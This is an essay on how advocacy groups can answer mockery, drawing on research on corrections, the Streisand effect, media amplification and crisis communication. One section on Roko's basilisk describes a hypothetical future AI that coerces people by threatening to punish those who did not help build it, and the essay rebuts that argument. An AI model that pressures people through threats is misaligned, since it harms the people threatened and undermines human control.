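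More recent experiments help explain why. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) gave 263 Americans a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them also read a correction. The correction weakened readers' belief in the fraud more than it weakened their inferences about the accused person's character and habits. This makes sense, because showing that someone did not commit a particular fraud does not show that they are honest in general. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults and several kinds of correction, found the same pattern.

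These results matter even more for ridicule. A false report of fraud makes a claim, and readers judge the person by it. But people who don't believe a joke may still think less of its target, so accurate figures can correct a belief they never held. Even someone who did believe that effective altruists spend more on shrimp would not learn from the figures that effective altruists love their children. A group that checks only whether people believe the charge may therefore decide that its reply worked when people think as poorly of the group as before.

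In the dissertation *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* (2026), van Huijstee found that negative claims about COVID-19 stayed persuasive after correction, while corrected positive claims left people with a worse opinion than they had before reading anything. A group that answers ridicule by exaggerating its achievements could therefore lose more than it gains if someone corrects the claims. Strong corrections with an explanation worked better than simple ones, but even these changed beliefs more than attitudes. In VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026), van Huijstee calls the remaining effect a "lasting stain".

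Correcting a mocker may not damage his reputation either. In an experiment by Nyhan and three colleagues, a fact-check of a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, whichever candidate they supported, but did not make them think less of Trump. A good rebuttal will probably not discredit the adviser who wrote the shrimp memo.

A false picture can also defeat a policy even while journalists are correcting it. In 2009, Sarah Palin popularized the claim that President Obama's health care bill would create "death panels". In fact, the bill would have paid for voluntary conversations between patients and doctors about end-of-life care. ABC News reported in a headline that experts had debunked the claim, but Congress still dropped the provision. The government later withdrew a regulation with the same purpose, fearing more controversy, and did not begin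 paying for the conversations until 2015. Nobody can tell from this one case whether more or earlier corrections would have saved the provision.

### Replying to a science denier in public

Most of these experiments gave people a claim and a correction to read on their own. Schmid and Betsch, in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), studied something closer to public ridicule, where an opponent and a defender address the same audience. In most of their six experiments, a science denier spoke against vaccination. One experiment used climate change instead, to test whether the results held for another subject. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Vaccines and Science Denialism*, participants heard or read the discussion as a radio show. The researchers measured participants' attitudes toward vaccination or action on climate change,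 and whether they intended to act.

An advocate for science could answer a denier with a topic rebuttal, which gives the facts about the subject, or a technique rebuttal, which points out the trick in the denier's argument. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* illustrates both with a denier who insists that vaccines should be 100% safe. A topic rebuttal would describe how safe vaccines are, while a technique rebuttal would point out that the denier is demanding the impossible, since no medical product is 100% safe.

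Across the six experiments, when nobody answered the denier, people thought less well of vaccination and the other recommended behaviors and had less intention of adopting them. Topic and technique rebuttals each reduced this damage, but combining them worked no better than using one alone. Schmid and Betsch found no backfire, even among groups they considered vulnerable to it, such as American conservatives.

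The technique rebuttal is useful to a speaker who doesn't know every fact, because deniers of very different sciences rely on the same few tricks. Schmid (2023) lists five in slides for a summer school: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, false logic and selective use of evidence. In his example of false logic, which is close to ridicule, a critic says Schmid is very young and only wants a great career, and so dismisses his claim that health communication works. A technique rebuttal would be that Schmid's age has no bearing on whether it works. The reply may not need to be especially polite, since a later study of social media, *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, found that hostility barely changed how persuasive rebuttals were.

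Even a good reply only limits the damage, so it may be best if the debate never happens. Jesse Singal, who wrote about the experiments for the British Psychological Society, notes that the advice to take part doesn't apply to advocates who can prevent the event by staying away. Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla may have been in that position, because *The Daily Show* built its segment on shrimp around an interview with him. Declining might have spared his charity the jokes, but he also would have missed the attention he wanted.

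The finding about silence is the strongest experimental evidence against ignoring an attack, but it only partly applies to jokes. The deniers made arguments, which can contain false facts or faulty reasoning for an advocate to expose, while Ronny Chieng mostly asked rhetorical questions about facts he had right. A listener who hears an argument against vaccines also expects the other guest to respond, so silence may look like defeat. Few viewers of a comedy show wait for the target's answer. An advocate who answers a denier also runs little risk of seeming humorless. Finally, Schmid and Betsch measured support for vaccination and similar behaviors, which is closer to support for a cause than to opinion of its advocates.

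The evidence therefore applies best to ridicule that contains an argument. A reply to the *Daily Show* segment could address the argument one forum commenter found in it, that there is no point in sparing an animal pain if it dies anyway. A topic rebuttal would describe how shrimp die on farms and what the charity changes. A technique rebuttal might be that the same reasoning would rule out painkillers for dying patients.

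### How to write a refutation

The *Debunking Handbook* recommends a reply in four parts. The writer states the fact, warns readers that a false claim is coming and repeats it once, explains why it is wrong or misleading, and ends by restating the fact. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues used a simpler form that worked well in their experiments. They repeated the claim, wrote "This is false", explained why in two or three sentences and cited a reputable source, all in about 60 words. For example, they corrected the claim that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat by explaining that it is made from yeast extract.

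"Shrimp over families" is harder to correct, because it is partly true. A large funder of effective altruist projects might write:

> Donors who follow GiveWell's advice have given $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 human lives. A political adviser wrote that effective altruists put "shrimp over families". That is misleading. We do pay to make the deaths of farmed shrimp less painful, because we think shrimp may be able to suffer. But last year we spent [number] times as much on people, and much of that money helps parents keep their children alive.

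The opening gives a true picture to readers who stop after one sentence. The charge appears once, beside the word "misleading", because people may remember a claim and miss a correction that comes much later. Many people would read only the headline, so it should not be "Do effective altruists put shrimp before families?" A duller headline, such as "What effective altruists fund", would be safer.

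The middle starts with a concession of what is true, gives a reason for it, then shows how the word "over" misleads, which makes it a technique rebuttal as well as a topic rebuttal. It leaves out any guess about why the adviser wrote the line. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) found no evidence that a correction works better if it also explains whether the false claim began as a lie or an honest mistake. The last sentence is for readers who concluded that effective altruists are cold, since figures alone wouldn't change that impression.

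The reply also depends on the missing number, because a funder that spent more on shrimp than on people would have to defend that choice openly. The Shrimp Welfare Project works only on shrimp, so it could not use this reply. It would need to explain why shrimp's pain matters and how little it costs to reduce.

The case for explaining why a claim is wrong is fairly strong, but the best order for the claim and the facts is uncertain. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer mention preliminary evidence that stating the false claim first, followed by two facts, works better than putting the claim between the facts. A plain style also seems safer than a clever one. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (Little and Sulik, 2025) studied replies to a popular jibe against evolution, "why are there still monkeys?". Americans who accepted evolution and Americans who denied it both rated literal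 explanations as clearer and more persuasive than analogies that imitated the jibe. But people can rate an explanation highly without changing their minds.

The riskiest part of the shrimp reply may be its comparison of spending. Ecker and colleagues warn that repeating an opponent's framing of an issue might do more damage than repeating his false claim. In their example, an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming, but he also leads them to think of climate policy as a matter of taxes. Similarly, a funder that compares its spending on shrimp with its spending on people accepts that the two compete. But if it leaves the comparison out, it doesn't answer the most damaging reading of the charge. Ecker and colleagues did not test the effect of repeating a frame, so a group that can afford it should show a few hundred strangers the reply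 with and without the comparison, and ask them what they think of the group as well as what they believe about its spending.

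## Does answering or suppressing mockery spread it?

Even if everyone who reads a reply accepts it, more people may learn of the joke than if the group had kept quiet. A survey of beliefs would not detect this failure. Advisers who warn of it often cite the singer and actress Barbra Streisand. Her case is an odd example because she sued a photographer rather than replying to anyone, and nobody had mocked her.

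### Six downloads

Kenneth Adelman, a retired software entrepreneur, photographed the California coast from a helicopter and put more than 12,000 of the pictures online to help people track erosion and argue for protecting the shore. One picture showed Barbra Streisand's clifftop house. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Streisand to Pay $177,000 for Photographer's Legal Fees* (2004), she objected after a visitor to the site added the caption "Streisand Estate, Malibu". In May 2003 she sued for invasion of privacy, seeking $10 million on each of five claims.

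Streisand's complaint suggested that thousands of people might already have downloaded the picture. Adelman's side checked and found six downloads in the previous three and a half months, out of 14,418 from the whole site, according to the court filing quoted in Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023). Two of the six were by her lawyers. People had also ordered three prints, two for Streisand and one for a neighbor who was fighting her building plans.

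Then newspapers around the world reported the lawsuit. Some accounts say more than 420,000 people visited the site within a month, though not all of them may have looked at her house. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) instead gives 420,000 as the number of times people downloaded the photograph. The rise was enormous either way. In December the judge dismissed the case, and Streisand had to pay Adelman's legal fees.

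Streisand wrote in her 2023 autobiography that she had only wanted her name taken off the photograph, and had assumed her lawyer asked for just that. Her lawyers also tried to file the suit under seal, which would have kept it from the public. If either plan had worked, hardly anyone would have heard of the photograph.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, coined the term "Streisand effect" in January 2005 while writing about a beach resort that had sent a legal threat to a website of urinal photographs.

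### What the effect requires

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. It needs three steps:

1. Someone tries to remove, block or punish a piece of information.
2. Other people discover the attempt.
3. They resent it or become curious, so they look at the information and pass it on.

*Exploring the Streisand Effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons for the third step. Censorship makes a good story whatever the censor was hiding, it suggests the hidden thing is worth knowing, and it offends people.

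A charity that answers a joke about shrimp by publishing its accounts hasn't tried to suppress the joke, so bystanders have nothing forbidden to look for and no bully to resent. The reply may still publicize the joke by repeating it. Studies of bans and lawsuits don't measure how much publicity a rebuttal creates, and Streisand's experience is not a reason to leave a joke unanswered.

Trying to suppress mockery can spread it, which is a good reason not to threaten a comedian. In 2003 Fox News sued Al Franken, then a comedian and commentator, for using its slogan "fair and balanced" in the title of a book about the political right. As Jansen and Martin recount, Fox lost, and the publicity sent the book to the top of the bestseller lists. A polite request can have the same result. When Beyoncé's publicist emailed BuzzFeed in 2013 asking it to remove some unflattering photographs of her Super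 Bowl performance, BuzzFeed published them again, and many more people saw them.

Some replies are harder to classify as either answering mockery or suppressing it. A group that demands an apology, or urges a broadcaster to drop a comedian, hasn't censored anyone, but onlookers may think it is trying to. Their impression matters more than the group's intention, because whether the mockery spreads depends on how they react.

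### How much bans backfire

The famous cases are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, measured it for the 25 books that American school districts and public libraries banned most often. A library supplier gave them loan records from 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022. They compared the change in each book's loans after its first ban with the change for 349 books on other subjects with similar numbers of loans before the bans.

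Loans of the banned books rose by 12% relative to the others. In states without any bans they rose by 11.2%, so news of the bans had spread far beyond the libraries involved. The increase came entirely from books by lesser-known authors, and it was larger for books that attracted a lot of attention on Twitter. This fits the three steps, because people have to hear about a ban before they can resent it. It also suggests that a charity's threats would help an obscure comedian more than a famous one, who already has an audience.

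Even 12% may be too high for a typical ban. Libraries banned 468 books in the period, and the researchers chose these 25 because they received the most attention. Libraries removed most of the others only in batches of eight or more titles, and those bans drew less coverage. Some of them may have worked as intended. All the bans were also local, so curious readers could still borrow the book elsewhere.

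Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that when politicians made book bans a campaign issue, Republican candidates for the House of Representatives tended to receive more donations relative to Democrats, though only in conservative states. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that an attempt at suppression can increase attention to its target and still benefit the people who made it.

Larger estimates often lack a comparison. In October 2020 Twitter blocked a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Users had been sharing the story about 5,500 times every 15 minutes, and shortly after the block they were sharing it about 10,000 times. The block may not have caused the increase, because the story was new and sharing might have kept accelerating anyway. Nobody could observe how the story would have spread without the block.

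The result was more complicated when China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the number of daily Instagram users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. Losing nearly half the users is the opposite of a Streisand effect, but the other 53% got around the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country. One of them, VPN Express, rose in one day from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

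A VPN opens every blocked site, not just Instagram. On the day China blocked Instagram, new Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600%, although Twitter had been blocked there since 2009. Hong Kong, where the protests were taking place but Instagram was not blocked, had no similar jump, so interest in the protests probably doesn't explain it. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also rose sharply. Political scientists call this a "gateway effect", because people who only wanted to get back on Instagram also gained access to everything else the government had blocked.

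The gateway effect depends on habit. Millions of people had been opening Instagram every day and had no good substitute for it. Few people need a particular joke about a charity in that way, so a charity that removed one would probably not send the joke's audience looking for others.

### Suppression that works

Censorship often succeeds, but its successes are hard to study because perfect censorship leaves no trace. Jansen and Martin point out that collections of Streisand effects have no control group, so they looked for secrets that had been kept for a long time before coming out. Soviet censors cut passages from the official "complete" works of Lenin, and most people learned of it only when the archives opened after 1991. American officials kept a plot by the CIA and the mafia to kill Fidel Castro deniable for about 15 years. Journalists pursued the rumors, but officials dismissed them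 as part of a lunatic fringe.

People living under censorship may also not bother to look for what it hides. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran a field experiment in China that gave people free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement did, and those who received it kept reading afterward, but they passed little of what they learned on to others.

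Jansen and Martin describe five ways powerful people avoid a backlash: hiding what they did, disparaging the target, interpreting events as harmless, sending complaints through official channels that look fair, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. Streisand did none of this well. She could not keep her lawsuit quiet, and demanding $50 million over a picture of the coast made her look like the bully.

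An advocacy group would probably do no better. It seldom has the power to intimidate anyone, and it depends on a reputation for openness that a discovered cover-up would damage. Being large offers little protection either. When McDonald's sued two British activists over a leaflet, an international campaign formed to support them. A small charity suing a comedian might hope that the public would see it as the underdog, but the comedian could read the lawyer's letter aloud to an audience and would have a good chance of being seen as the underdog instead.

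### Amplification and the tipping point

A reply or news report can amplify a charge even when nobody tries to censor it, because repeating the charge brings it to people's attention. Most of the advice on avoiding this amplification comes from research on journalists who covered people they disliked.

For *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), Whitney Phillips interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media about coverage of internet trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 American election. Many of the journalists feared that critical stories had made fringe figures famous, but they also saw dangers in keeping quiet. A less careful reporter might publish the story first, the public might never learn to recognize these groups' tactics, and the problem might continue anyway.

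Phillips suggests that reporters ask whether a story would do some good, whether it could cause harm, and whether it has passed a "tipping point", meaning that it has spread beyond the community where it began. An internet meme has passed that point when people outside the original group are sharing it widely. A mocked organization could ask whether a joke has passed it too. "Shrimp over families" had not when it was only in a White House memo, but it clearly had by the time a South African broadcaster carried it.

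The idea of a tipping point is sensible, but nobody seems to have measured where it lies. Researchers haven't agreed on a number of shares or readers, or shown that a story's growth changes suddenly at any point. Columbia Journalism Review, which credits the term to Claire Wardle of First Draft News and others, warned that writing about a story too early "will almost certainly push it past that", but offered no data. Phillips's interviews are useful evidence of what experienced journalists feared, but they can't show how far any of the stories would have spread without coverage.

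The best measurement Phillips cites is an experiment by King, Schneer and White (2017), who arranged for small and medium-sized news outlets to publish on chosen policy subjects and counted the social media posts that followed. Phillips reports that public conversation about a subject rose by about 62.7%, but King and colleagues had compared the extra posts from a whole week with the volume of a single ordinary day. The increase over the week was closer to 9%, which is still a lot for a few modest outlets. People were already discussing the subjects, such as immigration and jobs, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a charity brings up a joke about itself.

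In *Stop the Presses?*, Donovan and boyd use "strategic silence" to mean an editor's decision to withhold something for the public good. Their two cases are white violence and suicide. The fear with suicide is that some readers will imitate it, and Phillips recommends treating coordinated harassment as similarly contagious. The case for silence is much weaker when a charity is mocked, because people who read about the mockery may do nothing more harmful than laugh.

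A troll may lose most of his audience if every newspaper ignores him, but a mocked group doesn't have that much control over coverage. *The Daily Show* keeps all of its viewers even if the Shrimp Welfare Project ignores it. The group can withhold only its own response, and asking editors not to cover the mockery would be closer to Streisand's attempt at suppression.

Sometimes the mocker wants the target to help spread the mockery by answering it. *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism* (boyd, 2018), a talk to journalists, described the accusation that news and social media were biased against conservatives as a stunt designed to cause outrage and pressure the companies into reacting. Silence makes more sense against a mocker who needs a reaction than against a comedian who already has a weekly audience.

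Phillips has since become less confident that silence limits the spread of a message. In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* (2024), she writes that journalists' choices shape public discussion less than they did a few years earlier, because millions of people get their information from platforms such as TikTok. After many mainstream outlets stopped repeating Donald Trump's most outrageous claims, the claims kept circulating among his supporters, while many other people no longer knew he was making them. An advocacy group that ignores mockery could likewise not know what its opponents' audiences have heard about it.

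### When a reply costs more than it repairs

The choice depends partly on how many people have already heard the joke. The numbers below are invented. One unit of harm is the damage the joke does to one person's opinion of the group.

Suppose a joke has reached 100,000 people. The group's reply reaches 20% of them and repairs half the harm among those it reaches. It also brings the joke to 50,000 new people, who see the reply alongside it, so the joke does half its usual harm among them. The table compares this with the same reply to a joke that has reached 10 million people.

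| | Joke known to 100,000 | Joke known to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| People who knew the joke and see the reply | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harm repaired | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Newcomers who learn of the joke | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm added | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Net result | 15,000 worse | 975,000 better |

More generally, let *N* be the number of people who know the joke, *r* the share of them who see the reply, and *c* the share of the harm it repairs. Let *M* be the number of newcomers and *h* the share of the harm they are left with. Replying helps if

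*N* × *r* × *c* > *M* × *h*

With these numbers, the group should reply once more than 250,000 people know the joke. The threshold is lower if the reply is more persuasive or reaches fewer people who hadn't heard the joke.

The weakest assumption is *h*, the harm left in newcomers, because nobody seems to have measured it for ridicule. In Ecker and colleagues' experiments, corrections usually created no new believers. If opinions of the group behaved the same way, *h* would be close to zero and even the small joke would be worth answering. In the first column, the reply does as much good as harm when newcomers keep a fifth of the harm. If a good reply leaves newcomers liking the group better than before, *h* is negative and reaching them helps the group. But people can remember a joke after accepting every fact in the reply, so a group shouldn't count on this.

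The number of newcomers to the joke is also uncertain. It may be higher for better-known jokes, since reporters are more interested in replies to jokes their readers have heard of. In the second column, though, the reply would have to introduce two million people to the joke before it did more harm than good. Some of them would soon have heard it anyway, and may be better off hearing it with an answer.

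A more serious problem is that the people who see a reply are often the group's own supporters, whom the joke never harmed. If nine in ten viewers are supporters, the harm repaired falls to 1,000 units in the first column and 100,000 in the second. Answering the famous joke is still worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

Groups can also choose where to answer. A comment under the original video mostly reaches people who have just watched it, and a page on the group's website written for people who search for the charge mostly reaches people who already know it. A press release goes to many people who haven't heard the charge. The calculation covers only people's opinion of the group. A group that mainly wants to be noticed may welcome newcomers even if a few of them find it funny, as some effective altruists welcomed the attention of 2026.

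### Roko's basilisk

An early episode in AI safety involved both suppression and silence. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Roko suggested that a powerful future AI, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, because the prospect of punishment would give them a reason to help now. Someone who had never thought of the idea could not respond to the threat, so the AI would have no reason to punish him. Reading the argument might therefore put a person in danger, so the argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people who look at it.

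Roko's argument has a major flaw. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did years earlier, so the AI would have little reason to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky berated Roko in a comment, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject on the site until October 2015. He could have pointed out the flaw and left the post up instead.

This case had all three steps of the Streisand effect. Yudkowsky suppressed the post, the forum's readers noticed, and outsiders became curious about an idea that people who prided themselves on reasoning seemed afraid to discuss. In 2014 Slate introduced the basilisk to a general audience as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In 2018 a New York gossip column reported that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had connected over a pun on it. By then it was a standard joke that LessWrong's members had frightened themselves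 with a ghost story about a computer.

Few people who tell the joke think the basilisk is real, but the affair damaged the community's reputation. The deletion caused some of that damage directly, because it seemed to show that Yudkowsky believed the argument. In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right, and had been shocked that anyone who thought they had found a dangerous idea would publish it. He said his error was to shout at Roko without making clear that he did not accept the argument, and that he would have kept quiet if he had known how much attention the affair would attract.

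The basilisk might have become famous without the ban. A machine that builds a hell for its doubters is a memorable idea on its own, and public interest in AI was growing. The basilisk also took about four years to get wide attention, while Streisand's case took a few weeks. LessWrong's moderators have presumably deleted other posts that never became famous.

The ban was more clearly harmful once the story had spread beyond LessWrong. In 2010 only the forum's readers knew of the basilisk, and a public rebuttal might have introduced it to more people than it reassured. After Slate published an article about it, a clear explanation could have reached many people who already knew the joke and few who didn't. But the ban stayed in force for more than a year after the article appeared, so people who wanted to know what LessWrong's members really thought of the basilisk could not find them discussing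 it on the forum.

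## Denial, explanation and reform: experiments on organizations' replies

Most experiments on what organizations should say in reply to criticism come from public relations research, and they usually concern companies in trouble over a faulty product or a bad decision. Few involve jokes, but they compare different replies to the same charge, and one used a real animal welfare charity.

### Matching the reply to the blame

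W. Timothy Coombs, who studies how organizations communicate in a crisis, developed situational crisis communication theory to predict which reply best protects a reputation. It assumes that people who hear of something bad look for a cause, and get angry if they decide that someone could have prevented it. The theory works in three steps:

1. The organization estimates how much people blame it. They blame it least if it is a victim, as when someone spreads a false rumor about it. They blame it more for an accident, and most for misconduct or a mistake it could have avoided. A history of similar trouble raises the blame.
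2. It chooses a reply that accepts about as much responsibility as people already assign to it. A victim can deny the charge. After an accident, an organization can explain that it meant no harm, or that the damage is smaller than people think. If it was at fault, it should apologize or compensate people.
3. If it chooses the wrong reply, it pays for the mismatch. An organization that accepts too little responsibility does itself more harm when the truth comes out. One that accepts too much pays for an apology it didn't need, and may convince people that the trouble is worse than they had thought.

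In *The Amplified Crisis*, Schneider, Boman and Akin (2021) tested the recommended pairings on 623 Americans, who imagined having an account at a fictional bank. The table shows how participants rated the bank's reputation afterward, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What went wrong | Blame | The bank's reply | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside hacker attacked the bank | Low | Blamed the hacker | 3.75 |
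| The website had a security fault | Medium | Justified itself | 3.45 |
| An employee released account information | High | Apologized | 3.38 |

The ratings fall as the blame rises, which supports the first step. The experiment provides little evidence about the second and third, because each crisis appeared with only its recommended reply. The careless bank might have done just as well by blaming its employee.

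The evidence about denial is better. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial’s effectiveness in crisis communication*, ran two experiments about an organization whose managers were accused of misconduct. People were angrier and thought less of the organization if it had denied responsibility and then turned out to be guilty. A guilty organization kept a better reputation if it had responded with positive action than if it had denied the charge or said nothing. Coombs and colleagues argue that earlier experiments made denial look too good because they left out later findings of guilt.

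Denial is therefore a gamble on what people will learn later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a denial leaves a group's rating at 5.0 if nobody ever contradicts it and at 2.0 if someone does. An explanation that admits the awkward facts leaves the rating at 4.4 or 3.8. If *p* is the chance that damaging evidence comes out, the denial is better on average only when

5.0 − 3.0*p* > 4.4 − 0.6*p*

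which means that *p* must be below one in four. "We have never put shrimp first" would be a bad bet by this standard, since an opponent needs to find only one donor who gives to shrimp and to nothing else.

Coombs, in *State of Crisis Communication*, recommends denial only against rumors and other false information, and warns against it even when it is unclear who is responsible. He says a denial should come quickly, with evidence and an account of what actually happened. During a 2009 recall of peanut paste, many Americans wrongly thought that jars of peanut butter were included. The three largest brands posted statements on their home pages denying any recall and explaining the situation.

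Coombs also recommends disclosing bad news early, and describes the evidence for this as consistent and strong. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when a defendant reveals a weakness in his own case before the prosecutor can. Several experiments have found that an organization suffers less if it is the first to report its own crisis. An effective altruist funder could do the same by publishing what it spends on shrimp welfare, and why, before a hostile journalist does. But this might draw the attention of people who would otherwise never have heard about the spending. The experiments don't measure that risk, because in them the bad news always came out.

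### Charges made in public

Ridicule seldom fits this theory well, because there has been no accident and nobody is hurt. A comedian just thinks the organization's normal work is absurd. A closer category is the paracrisis, which Coombs and Holladay (2012) describe in *The Paracrisis* as a public charge of irresponsible conduct that threatens an organization's reputation but doesn't disrupt its work. It can look like a crisis, and the organization has to respond in some way, but Coombs and Holladay don't think it justifies calling in the crisis team.

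A manager who notices an ordinary risk can investigate and fix it before outsiders hear about it. In a paracrisis, outsiders are watching while she decides what to do. They can see three days of silence or an angry letter, and either may become a story of its own. The reply therefore affects bystanders as well as the people who made the charge. An overreaction may also turn a minor complaint into a real crisis.

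Coombs describes two kinds of paracrisis that are close to ridicule. The first is venting, when people want to hurt an organization rather than get a problem solved. Soon after a labor dispute had grounded its planes, the airline Qantas invited Twitter users to describe their perfect luxury vacation, and most of the replies mocked the airline. Coombs recommends "a sense of humor and a thick skin" in such cases, and letting people have their say.

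The second kind is a challenge, in which critics claim that an organization's usual practices are immoral. Coombs finds challenges the hardest to advise on, because people disagree about the moral question. When critics attacked the clothing company H&M over hazardous chemicals, it agreed to remove some of the chemicals from its supply chain. When critics attacked a graham cracker commercial that showed a same-sex couple, the company defended the commercial. Both companies faced strong opposition on social media but responded in opposite ways, and they could not have chosen those responses by formula.

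"Shrimp over families" is partly venting and partly a challenge. The adviser who wrote it probably didn't want a conversation about shrimp, so the advice on venting would be not to reply. But he also accused effective altruists of having immoral priorities, and some bystanders may want to know whether the accusation is fair.

Coombs lists a few signs that a challenge is becoming dangerous: news outlets start to report it, negative comments keep increasing, the challenge spreads to other platforms, or the challengers are skilled or have forced other organizations to change. These signs resemble Whitney Phillips's tipping point, and researchers haven't measured them any better. Coombs calls them rough markers and describes the advice on paracrises as "still speculative".

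### Reform, refutation, silence and humor

Honisch and Más Manchón (2020) tested some of this advice in *The Effects of Paracrisis Origin and Response Strategy*. They wrote Facebook paracrises for fictional international IT suppliers and compared four replies: reform (changing the practice that people object to), refutation (arguing that the practice is acceptable), refusal (ignoring the charge) and a joke.

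In one experiment the company had caused its own trouble, and in another the trouble came from outside. In both, reform was best for the company's reputation and for how people said they would behave toward it, and humor was worst. A company that didn't intend to change would apparently have done better to ignore the charge than to joke about it.

In both experiments, each participant judged all the replies (a within-subjects design). This makes the comparison more precise, because someone who rates generously will do so for every reply. It may also exaggerate the differences, because someone who has just read that a company will fix a problem is likely to find a joke about the same problem irritating. On Facebook, she would have seen only one of the two replies.

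The fictional IT suppliers limit the results further. Participants had no history with these companies, so nobody felt loyal to them or knew them for being funny. A made-up company can announce a new policy without firing anyone, losing money or angering people who liked the old one, and participants had little reason to doubt that it would follow through. An IT supplier can also change most of its practices and stay in the same business.

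These were also charges of bad conduct, and a company that jokes in reply to a customer's serious complaint may seem not to care. A joke in reply to another joke could go over better, so the result is weaker evidence about that case.

Some experiments find that the choice of reply makes no difference. In one, 120 Dutch and 120 American participants read a fictional news article about an organization in crisis and the organization's reply. Neither the strategy nor the tone of the reply affected the organization's reputation or how much participants trusted it. Because the 240 participants were divided among many versions, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it should have detected a large one.

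### Worms, witches and denials

In the late 1970s a rumor spread in the United States that McDonald's put worms in its hamburgers. Tybout, Calder and Sternthal (1981), in *Using information processing theory to design marketing strategies*, used the rumor to compare a direct refutation with two less obvious replies. They suspected that the rumor did harm by linking McDonald's to worms in people's memories, whether or not anyone believed it. Even a denial makes customers think about worms and hamburgers together.

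One alternative to refuting the rumor was to change what people associated with worms. Participants who had heard the rumor also heard that a good French restaurant served a sauce made with worms. The other was to bring different thoughts about McDonald's to mind, by asking people questions about the branch they usually visited. Both reduced the rumor's effect on how people rated the food, but the refutation did not.

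Tybout and colleagues measured how people felt about a restaurant, while the later studies of corrections, which usually found that refutations work, mostly measured whether people believed a claim. This may explain why the results seem to conflict. Someone can be certain that her hamburger is beef and still enjoy it less because she is thinking about worms. Ridicule may similarly make people like a group less without changing what they believe about it.

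Advocacy groups could copy the questions more easily than the French sauce. A charity that talks mostly about the parents and children it has helped gives people something else to think of when they hear its name. However, the experiment took place in a laboratory, where the researchers controlled what people thought about next. Outside the laboratory, opponents would keep repeating the ridicule.

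A denial's effect also depends on what people say when they retell the rumor. The Kellogg School of Management describes four experiments on how rumors change as people pass them on. In one, participants passed along a chain a message that a restaurant was using worm meat in its burgers. They repeated the rumor but tended to leave out their doubts, so people further down the chain heard a more certain-sounding version. If a denial only makes someone doubt a rumor, the people he tells may therefore still believe it.

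In 1981, Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper headlines that made an accusation against a political candidate, asked whether it was true, denied it, or reported something harmless. Questions, such as whether a candidate had links to the Mafia, hurt candidates nearly as much as direct accusations, even when they came from a newspaper with little credibility. Denials did less damage but still left a somewhat worse impression than harmless headlines.

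Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) suggest in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people treat a question as weak evidence for what it assumes, because they expect the person asking to have a reason for it. The answer can then strengthen that impression, because cooperative people tend to answer within the terms of the question. Suppose an interviewer asks a charity's founder when he began to care so much about shrimp. He describes a visit to a shrimp farm, and the audience comes away thinking that he cares about little else. He might do better to say first that he also cares about people, even if that sounds less friendly.

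The best-known denial of this kind is probably Christine O'Donnell's. In 2010, when she was the Republican candidate for the Senate in Delaware, the comedian Bill Maher broadcast an old clip in which she said she had "dabbled into witchcraft". Her campaign answered with a television advertisement that opened with "I'm not a witch". *Saturday Night Live* parodied it within days, and O'Donnell lost the election by about 17 points.

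The advertisement did several things that the experiments suggest avoiding. It began with the charge, gave no evidence or explanation, and probably introduced some voters to the subject. But polls showed her far behind before it was broadcast, and voters had many other reasons to reject her. Nobody can know how she would have done if she had talked about taxes instead. The parody suggests that the denial drew attention by giving comedians new material, but the advertisement may not have lost her any votes.

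Even a well-supported denial can fail if it leaves people wondering what happened. In another experiment, people read news reports about a fictional Alaska state senator, Don Swensen, who had resigned amid rumors of corruption. Learning that he had left for a different job did more to clear his name than a denial backed by strong evidence. Like the correction about the warehouse fire, the denial gave no other reason for what happened. O'Donnell could similarly have told the story behind the clip, perhaps as a silly thing she did as a teenager.

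### Warning people before the attack

Most of these studies examine organizations quite unlike advocacy groups. But Boman (2021), in *Examining characteristics of prebunking strategies to overcome PR disinformation attacks*, used a real advocacy group, the Humane Society of the United States, and a real opponent, Humane Watch, which says the Humane Society misuses donations. Boman treats Humane Watch's campaign as "astroturf", meaning that it poses as a movement of ordinary citizens but is run by an organization with its own interests.

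Prebunking means warning people about a misleading attack and answering it before they encounter it. It comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. Someone who has seen a weak form of an argument, along with reasons to reject it, should find it easier to resist the full version later.

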